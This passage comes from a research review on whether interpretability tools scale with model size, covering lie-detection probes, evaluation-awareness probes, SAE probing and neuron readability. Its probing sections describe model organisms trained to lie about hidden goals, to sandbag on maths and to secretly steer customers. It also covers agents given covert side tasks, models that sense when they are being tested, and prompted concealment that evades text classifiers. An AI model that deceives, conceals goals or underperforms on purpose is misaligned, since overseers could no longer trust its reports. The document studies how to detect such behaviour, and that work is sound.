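- a new "Did-You-Lie" probe, which researchers train on activations recorded after asking the model whether it lied

For each model, the researchers selected trivia questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so it presumably knew the answers. They then gave the model one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and detector performance ranging from 0.41 to 0.71.

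Cooney and colleagues measured this trend against a general index of capability, not parameter count. The two can differ greatly. On the index they used, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 ranks below a newer Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. The study therefore shows that lies are easier to detect in more capable models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes within the same families and used a more realistic task. They gave AI agents ordinary work with software tools and told some to pursue a hidden side task as well. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, followed by an answer, and applied a probe to the resulting activations. In both the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families, almost every type of probe improved with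 model size, and every type did far worse on the smallest model than on the others. On the largest models, most probes had an AUROC above 0.90.

These probes were trained on about 153,000 transcripts, and performance was still improving when the data ran out. More expressive probes also helped on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, where a combination of linear probes scored 0.89 and a small transformer that reads activations from many layers and tokens scored 0.98. If the largest models consistently showed that gap, simple probes would be falling behind even though the activations still contained the information. But one model is not enough to establish this, and on the other larger models the types of probe scored within 0.05 of one another.

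FAR.AI, the research organisation behind *Telling FIBS*, has also studied the use of lie detectors during training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that with a detector set to catch 99% of deceptive responses, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. Because the researchers fixed the detection rate, this result mostly concerns how models respond to such training and adds little to the evidence that larger models are easier to probe.

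### Models trained to lie

When someone prompts a model to lie, the instruction leaves traces in the activations, and a probe may detect those instead of the lie. Safety researchers worry about a model that has acquired a hidden goal in training and lies about it unprompted. Nobody has a natural example to test, so researchers build "model organisms", which are models they deliberately train to have some flaw.

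Cooney and colleagues argue that many existing model organisms may not be lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex. They therefore trained 13 model organisms whose written reasoning revealed a belief that their answers denied. For example, one reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine word endings when translating into French, but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender.

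All but one of the detectors did much worse on these organisms. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so 0.5 is chance. The detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies in the original models. On the organisms, the Apollo probe fell to 0.52, the classifier based on unrelated questions to 0.50 and the Did-You-Lie probe to 0.65. The language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed that they were lying.

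Training seems to explain the failure of only one of the three detectors, the Did-You-Lie probe. When the researchers prompted ordinary models to behave like the organisms that hid the user's gender, that probe worked well but the other two failed. Those two apparently struggle with this kind of lie whether it is trained or prompted. All 13 organisms have 27 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show whether the detectors' weakness grows with model size.

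A few months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues retested seven of the organisms and a new one of their own, using probes trained on their much larger dataset. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately underperformed at maths. They argue that the maths organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks. When they included an example of its behaviour in the conversation, AUROC rose to 0.93.

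The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold for calling something a lie, and a threshold set on one kind of data may be wrong for another. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks lies above honest statements, so it can stay high when a fixed threshold fails. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the cases in which a monitor reading the model's reasoning agreed with the label. Even so, near-chance detection on these model organisms seems to reflect the probes and data used at the time more than a limit on probing.

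Reading the model's activations may not have been necessary, however. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a baseline that appends a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares how likely the model is to admit or deny lying. The baseline's median AUROC across the eight organisms was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most expressive probe.

Their own organism secretly steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider. The probe recognised its denials almost perfectly when the prompt identified the user as a business customer, but flagged only 2% of denials when the user was non-paying. The researchers had trained the model to behave normally with non-paying users, and they suggest that it might not "believe" it has the goal in that role. An auditor who probes a model in the wrong role could therefore miss the goal, even with an accurate probe.

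### Evaluation awareness

Several groups have probed models for evaluation awareness, meaning information about whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) report that this awareness increases with model size according to a power law, across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They applied the subtraction recipe to 203 contrasting pairs of prompts to get a direction, then tested it on 400 prompts from a separate dataset.

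Three choices weaken the conclusion. The main fit excludes Qwen models, partly because earlier work suggested that they had seen benchmark questions in training, but Qwen also broke the trend. Each model's score comes from its best layer, which was chosen on the same data used to report the score. The score is how far AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.2, which ranks most cases backwards, counts as much as one with 0.8. This is a reasonable measure of whether the information is present, but a monitor that ranks cases backwards would mislead anyone who relied on it.

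*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied a similar method to 11 models, with more sizes per family, and found no general increase. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test, as a rough check on what the model could report.

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
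| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |

In Gemma 2, the probe got steadily worse as model size increased, but so did the models' own answers. The larger Gemma models may represent the distinction less clearly. If so, the probe's lower scores correctly reflect a change in the models. In Qwen 2.5, the probe's accuracy went up and down as model size increased, and the 3-billion-parameter model had the best probe score in the family although its own answers were no better than guesses. A probe can thus be good at detecting information that a model can't or doesn't output, which is another reason not to treat a probe's score as evidence that the model uses the information.

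Manek checked whether the Qwen models had memorised the test prompts and found no sign of it, so there is less reason to exclude them. He also found that the best layer was near the end of the network in most of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models, but much earlier in the largest. A comparison at one fixed depth could not have separated this shift from a change in how strongly the model represented the distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in each of six newer models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. Many models evidently represent the distinction, but the claim that it grows by a universal law has not held up under closer sampling.

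### Apparent declines in larger models

Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) report in *Seamless Deception* that larger models are better at concealing knowledge. They had models hide their knowledge of a topic, such as athletes or wars, and then write short stories unrelated to it. They trained a classifier to identify from the stories which models were hiding something. When the concealment came from fine-tuning, accuracy was above 95%, probably because fine-tuning had made the writing less fluent and more repetitive. When the concealment came only from a prompt, accuracy was at most 73% on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, even when the classifier had been trained on stories from the same model.

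Across six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, concealment by prompting became harder to detect as size increased, while concealment by fine-tuning remained easy to detect at every size. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier did no better than chance, and making it larger didn't help.

This decline with size is real, but it isn't a decline in post-hoc interpretability, because the classifier reads only text, not activations. If outputs become less revealing as models grow, the simpler method of classifying text gets weaker and internal methods become more valuable. Ashok and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to model weights. Their experiments did not include a probe, so they don't show whether one would have succeeded where the classifier failed.

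*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) shows the clearest decline in probes themselves. Kumar told four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to answer factual questions either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods, and trained a logistic regression on activations from the final token to tell the two apart. On new examples of the same kind, AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. When the models answered in eight unusual styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and Shakespeare, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.485 for the one with 27 billion.

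Kumar concludes that narrow training data, rather than scale, caused the decline that makes the larger model look much harder to probe on those figures. When Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data, AUROC on the other four rose to 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger. The information was already present in the models, but the original probe had learned to rely on something that changed with style. A larger model may represent more incidental details of a text, which would give a narrowly trained probe more shortcuts to learn.

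He tested the remedy on only two sizes of one model family. There is also some doubt about what the probes detected. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may have been true, because the model had ignored the instruction to lie. A probe that scores almost perfectly on such data is probably detecting the instruction, or the model's attempt to follow it, more than whether the answer is false.

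Kumar also tested whether larger models need more complicated probes, much as they need wider dictionaries. He compressed the activations to their main directions of variation before training the probes. With one direction, AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80, so no single direction of this kind was enough. With five, it was above 0.90 at every size and highest for the largest model. Kumar found no sign, at least within this family, that deception was spread over more directions as models grew.

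### Transfer to new data

Most of the scaling studies measure how probe accuracy changes with model size when the training and test data stay the same. Even when accuracy improves with model size, a probe can still perform poorly on data unlike its training data.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported the early optimistic result in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes on simple instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on short role-playing scenarios, then tested them on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. That still shows considerable transfer, but it means the probes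 missed about 27% of deceptive responses instead of at most 4%.

Kumar trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on another. To check whether the probe was at the wrong layer, he retrained it on the original data at the layer that worked best for the new data. Transfer got slightly worse, and large AUROC gaps remained, at 0.336 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.425 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The different kinds of deception apparently lie along different directions. The gap was wider in the larger model, but two sizes from one family are weak evidence of a trend, especially since the other apparent decline he found disappeared with better training data.

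An earlier result suggests the opposite. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, a researcher reports testing probes for the truth of statements on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and says the probes seemed to transfer better in the larger models. The researcher's explanation is that small models represent surface features of a statement, while larger ones also represent more general ideas such as truth. A probe trained on a small model would then learn a surface feature that stops being useful when the subject changes.

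Developers who deploy probes face the same problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that existing probes generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones, and they designed new types that handled the change. As with style in Kumar's study and lying organisms in *Telling FIBS*, researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy by improving the probe or its data. But each repair requires someone to anticipate the change, and nobody has a list of the ways a future model's deception might differ from the training examples.

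### Whether sparse dictionaries add anything

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might help probes transfer. A probe built from a few SAE latents can use only those latents, whereas a linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including accidental ones. If the latents stand for real concepts, the SAE probe should be less likely to learn a shortcut.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in work published in March 2025. They tried to detect prompts with harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B, training on 4,046 examples and testing on 3,850 from different datasets with new ways of disguising harmful requests. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for the number of words in a dangerous-sounding text. The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training examples,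 while about 20 latents could but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data, where the team had expected them to do well.

The SAEs had been trained on general text, so the team fine-tuned them on conversations, which closed about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar data, so the SAE was apparently losing information about harmful intent. These results contributed to the team's decision to make SAE research a lower priority.

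Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they found the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. Besides comparing average scores, they tested whether a researcher who already had the five methods would gain by adding SAE probes. To simulate the researcher's choice, they picked the method that did best on each task's validation data and evaluated it on a test set.

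With plenty of clean data, the researcher picked an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This can happen when an added option does well on validation data but poorly on test data. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class rare or mislabeling some examples. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. They also often transferred worse than logistic regression on eight datasets with altered test examples, such as text in a different language.

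Dictionary width made relatively little difference to these probes across SAEs with 16 thousand to 1 million latents. Allowing more latents to be active at once helped more. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to practical usefulness. Larger and more accurate dictionaries may therefore help little on such tasks, regardless of the error floor. The same group replicated its main results on Llama 3.1 8B, but that model is nearly the same size as the first, so the comparison can't show a trend with model size.

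Only *AxBench* varied model size, testing Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters at two layers each. Its 500 concepts came from the automatic labels of SAE latents, which should have favoured the SAEs. The table gives averages over the two layers, using AUROC for detection and a score from 0 to 2 for steering.

| Method | Detection, 2B | Detection, 9B | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
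| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Difference between averages | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent chosen with examples | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Word counts | 0.92 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Prompting a language model | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1.07 |

When Wu and colleagues chose SAE latents by their automatic labels, detection scores were 0.10 lower in the larger model. The decline disappeared when they used labelled examples to pick the best latent from the same dictionary. The larger model's dictionary still contained a useful latent for most concepts, but the automatic labels often failed to identify it. Finding the right latent without labelled examples may therefore get harder as models grow, though a comparison of two sizes using two different sets of concepts can't establish this. Even the latents picked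 with labelled examples did only about as well as a classifier that used word counts alone.

Steering with SAEs became less useful relative to prompting as the model grew. SAE steering scored equally low at both sizes, while prompting's score rose by half because the larger model was better at following instructions. Prompting scored about four times as high as SAE steering on the smaller model and more than six times as high on the larger one.

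Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the benchmark had underestimated SAEs. They replaced the automatic labels by matching latents to the tags that users had given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On Gemma 2 9B, the SAEs then improved greatly and came close to the benchmark's score of about 0.59 for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but they still fell short of prompting.

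The reply confirms that poor labels explain much of the earlier failure. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags that passed their filters, whereas *AxBench* fixed its concepts in advance. Their result shows what SAEs can do for concepts they have captured well, but not how many such concepts there are. It also depends on labelled data, and anyone who has that can train a linear probe without first training a dictionary.

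Dictionaries might still reveal things nobody thought to label, as they did in one case for Smith and colleagues. Before their main experiment, they noticed from SAE latents that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in trivial ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences, which any probe could have used as a shortcut. But they thought they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs, given more time. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked for similar faults in their own datasets, simpler methods worked about as well as SAEs.

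## Whether individual neurons stay readable as models grow

If neurons are readable, researchers can study MLP layers without a dictionary. Until 2026 most of the evidence was discouraging, and in the best-known comparisons, readability either did not improve or declined as models grew.

### Early tests on image and language models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could interpret 767 randomly chosen units from nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). For each unit, crowd workers saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

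Workers were right about 80% of the time on all nine models. If workers guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60% of trials. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Training on 400 million images instead of 1 million made little difference.

The workers also understood little about a unit beyond its strongest examples. In the main test, the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues retested two of the models with slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply.

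This is evidence of a flat trend, but only across a 13-fold range of small models that also differ in design. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, an even older image model, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This result comes from a single model, so it doesn't show how readability changes with size.

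Neurons looked less readable in language models. In 2023 Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Since neurons were hard to read even in a model this small, size can't have been the only problem.

The same year, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the work of describing neurons. GPT-4 received passages that activated a neuron and wrote a description, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. The team did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to Cammarata, who started the project, about 1.7% counted as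 interpretable on the most generous measure.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reports that the method also worked worse on larger subject models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. The decline is real, but the explainer may be part of the cause. According to OpenAI's announcement, more capable explainers scored higher, and even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. A weak explainer may fail more often on subtle neurons, and larger models may have more of them. Scores rose when researchers trained the subject model with a different activation function, so a model's design also affects how readable its neurons are.

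### Cammarata's image models

Cammarata makes a similar argument about design in an essay. After he modernised InceptionV1's architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all of them were broadly readable.

InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the crowd-worker study. Cammarata thinks later architectures made neurons more readable, but the crowd workers found newer models no easier than GoogLeNet. Several differences could explain the disagreement. Cammarata's strongest claim is about the last layer, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units throughout each network. Their sample also included some skip-connection outputs, which resemble the residual stream more than they resemble neurons. And Cammarata is an expert who spent months with his networks, while the workers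 had 18 example images and a few practice rounds.

The 300-fold series is still the better test of the effect of size, because it varies the size of one design over a much wider range. But "broadly legible" is Cammarata's own judgement, and nobody has yet run a blind test on his networks like the one the crowd workers took.

### Poles and thresholds

For language models, Cammarata counts poles instead of neurons. In most recent models each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream $h$:

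$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h), \qquad \text{output} = a\,w$$

The vectors $g$, $u$ and $w$ are fixed after training. SiLU is close to zero when its input is very negative and close to the input itself when it is large and positive, so $g \cdot h$ acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation $a$ takes the sign of $u \cdot h$, so the neuron adds a positive multiple of either $w$ or $-w$ to the stream. These two directions are the neuron's poles, and they can serve different functions.

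According to Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole would count as two poles with one job each. If a neuron's two poles were independent in this respect, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

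The estimate also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. The *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Counting weak activations therefore adds related concepts, and the auditor has to decide whether to treat Trump and a MAGA hat as one concept or two. Cammarata says the result also depends on the layer and on whether the cutoff is a percentile or a fraction of the strongest activation. Counting only strong activations, he judged that about 97% of neurons in the sets he examined most closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small.

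The subject models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the 2023 figure of 1.7% and the 2026 figure of 90%, so the rise does not measure progress. The 2023 figure is the share of neurons whose descriptions predicted their activations, and the 2026 figure is the share of poles whose uses seemed to belong together.

### Testing recursive generalization

Cammarata's idea that neurons branch out into new functions during training, which is called recursive generalization, first appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper he worked on. He has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, which still produces messy later layers, and tracked the least legible neurons he could find. Even these seemed to branch out into related functions.

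An imaginative reader can connect almost any two concepts once they know that both activate the same neuron. Cats and car fronts share a V shape, but a reader could also have found a link between cats and kettles. Watching a neuron during training is a better test, because the theory predicts that each new function should begin close to something the neuron already detects. If networks combined concepts only because they seldom occur together, the new function could begin anywhere. In a fair version of the test, judges would rate how related the old and new functions are without knowing which pairs came from the same neuron.

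Even if the theory is right, it helps less with a finished model. Someone who sees only the final weights doesn't know which of a neuron's functions came first, and saved copies from earlier in training are often unavailable. They also have to find all of the functions. A neuron that responds to "do it yourself" and to "iy" has an understandable history, but a label that mentions only one of them will wrongly predict how the neuron responds to the other.

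### Three tests on one language model

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In this model, each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token.

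They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For every token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

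A 2.9% rise is modest but not trivial. If a tenfold increase in training compute lowers loss by about a tenth, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to losing a little under half the compute:

$$10^{\,\ln 1.029 / \ln (1/0.9)} \approx 1.9$$

By the same rough conversion, the reduced model performs like one trained with 54% of the compute. For GPT-4, the figure was 10% when researchers replaced one layer's residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction. The comparison favours neurons, but the models differ and the experiments altered different things.

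Tigges and colleagues described the neurons using AI research agents that could run experiments. They traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" with similar causes and effects. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping activations by what the network does with them avoids some of the argument over whether two topics are related.

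In the detection test, a judge model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. Random text rarely contains anything close to the concept, so even a description that is too broad can do well. Accuracy of 95% would also be poor for a neuron that seldom fires. If a neuron fired in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge was right 95% of the time both when it fired and when it didn't, the neuron would fire in only about 2% of the passages the judge flagged.

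In a harder test, researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its activations with ones a judge had guessed token by token from the neuron's description. This restored 73% of the performance that could be restored, though the test covered only strong activations. In a further test, agents used descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that was vague, or that fitted the corpus by accident, would probably fail this test.

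Tigges and colleagues justify focusing on strong activations by reporting that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. In the crowd-worker study, people's understanding had already fallen sharply at the 99th percentile, well inside the range that Tigges and colleagues consider most important. Agents that can run experiments on a language model may succeed where people given 18 images failed, but the crowd-worker result is a reason to check descriptions throughout that range, not only at its extreme.

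They also concede that some neurons are polysemantic, with several unrelated functions. All the main figures come from one model, so they show a high level of readability but can't show whether it changes with size. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. If the same tests confirmed those results, they would be evidence against a steep decline.

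### Reading a neuron by its output

Many neurons may have looked incoherent because researchers described only what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic from its inputs, because it fires on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, for the tool John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

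To read these outputs, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, and answered three common objections to studying neurons:

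- A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a label doesn't need a separate translation for each layer.
- Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could contribute two unrelated concepts at different times but never both at once. The J-lens also looks for words, so it may misdescribe a neuron whose output has no natural translation into words. Gurnee and colleagues describe the concepts it finds as sitting on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing", and neurons that take part in that processing may have such outputs.

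In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons for safety tasks. An AI agent or a simple search chose the neurons from their descriptions and outputs, without any training on labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Seeing which neurons had changed from the original model also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models.

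These results resemble those for SAEs in that a classifier trained on labelled examples usually still performs better. But neurons need no extra training, while an SAE must first be trained on billions of tokens. On the usefulness curve, a tool that needs no training can be worthwhile even when it is somewhat less accurate, particularly when nobody has labelled examples of the behaviour. Shone and Dunlap don't report whether the advantage grows or shrinks with model size.

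### Neurons that recur in different models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, did measure a trend, and it is less encouraging than the word "clean" suggests. They looked for "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in independently trained models. To find them in two language models, they:

1. ran both models on the same 10 million or so tokens of text;
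2. calculated how strongly the activations of each neuron in one model correlated with those of each neuron in the other;
3. kept the pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match.

They repeated this at several sizes, using language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters and image models with 80 million to 5 billion. The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. Across the language models, the total number of neurons rose about 50-fold, from about 40,000 to 2 million. The exponents imply that Rosetta neurons became 7 to 15 times as numerous over that range, while their share of all neurons fell to 14–31% of its starting value. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

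The Rosetta neurons became more selective as models grew. For language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output with the output direction for every token in the vocabulary, and measured how much a few tokens stood out. This measure rose with model size for Rosetta neurons, but its average for other neurons stayed near zero at every size. For image models, they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each neuron's 20 most activating images showed one coherent feature. Rosetta neurons became more coherent by this measure as models grew, while other neurons became less coherent.

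Dravid and colleagues explain the split with a model in which concepts compete for a limited number of neurons. Suppose the concept ranked $r$ in importance has a value $w_r$ proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and let $s_r$ be how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. A network with $N$ neurons then has to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

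where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a concept cleaner brings smaller and smaller benefits. At the best allocation, every concept that gets any of the budget must offer the same benefit from a little more, which gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad r_0 \propto N^{1/\beta}$$

and $s_r = 0$ for every concept ranked below $r_0$. The number of cleanly isolated concepts therefore grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than the number of neurons, because much of the extra capacity goes into making the most important concepts cleaner still. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

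The model assumes superposition, which Cammarata disputes, so a good fit doesn't settle the disagreement. The measurements may also make ordinary neurons look less readable than they are. A neuron whose output is used by later neurons may not favour any particular token, even if its function is easy to describe. A readable neuron found in only one model doesn't count as a Rosetta neuron. Dravid and colleagues establish that one kind of readable neuron gets better and more numerous as models grow, but makes up a shrinking share of the network.

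As models grew, Rosetta neurons responded more often to specialised material such as code and mathematics, and the best of these neurons can be very accurate detectors. Dravid and colleagues used the activations of one JavaScript neuron, from a model with 6.9 billion parameters, to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. It scored 0.98 on F1, which is 1 when a selection includes everything it should and nothing else. Another neuron that fired on JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. Looking at a few strongly activating passages might not have distinguished the two neurons.

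### How many neurons each token needs

The reply by inneratom-ai on 28 November extends the sparsity test of Tigges and colleagues from one model to 23, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen are dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token, and six are mixture-of-experts models. The study measures how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

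In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The parameter count rose 100-fold over the same range. If the relationship is a power law, a calculation from these endpoints gives its exponent:

$$\frac{\ln 20.5}{\ln 100} \approx 0.66$$

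A Gemma model with ten times the parameters would need about 4.5 times as many neurons per token. The same calculation gives smaller increases for the other dense families.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase | Calculated exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | 0.57 |
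| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | 0.43 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | 0.24 |

The exponents for OLMo and Granite cover narrow ranges, so small differences between individual models could change them substantially. The number of neurons needed also depends on model design. Granite's 8-billion-parameter model needs 170,000 neurons, while OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model needs 105,000. Still, in all four families, larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

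A fixed percentage may also be too lenient for larger models, since the same rise in loss is equivalent to losing a larger share of their training compute. Holding that share constant instead would probably have made the number of neurons needed rise faster with model size.

The reply also qualifies the original result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts but left the shared expert untouched. If its neurons are counted too, the model kept about 18% of the neurons active on each token. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. That is still sparse, and lower than the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model, but it is about one and a half times the published figure.

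Routing also complicates measurements of selectivity, because an expert's neurons look unusually selective when researchers measure them only on the tokens the router sends there. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, instead of using the router's choices, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens rather than from the neurons. This may not apply to the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. The study did not include this check on that model.

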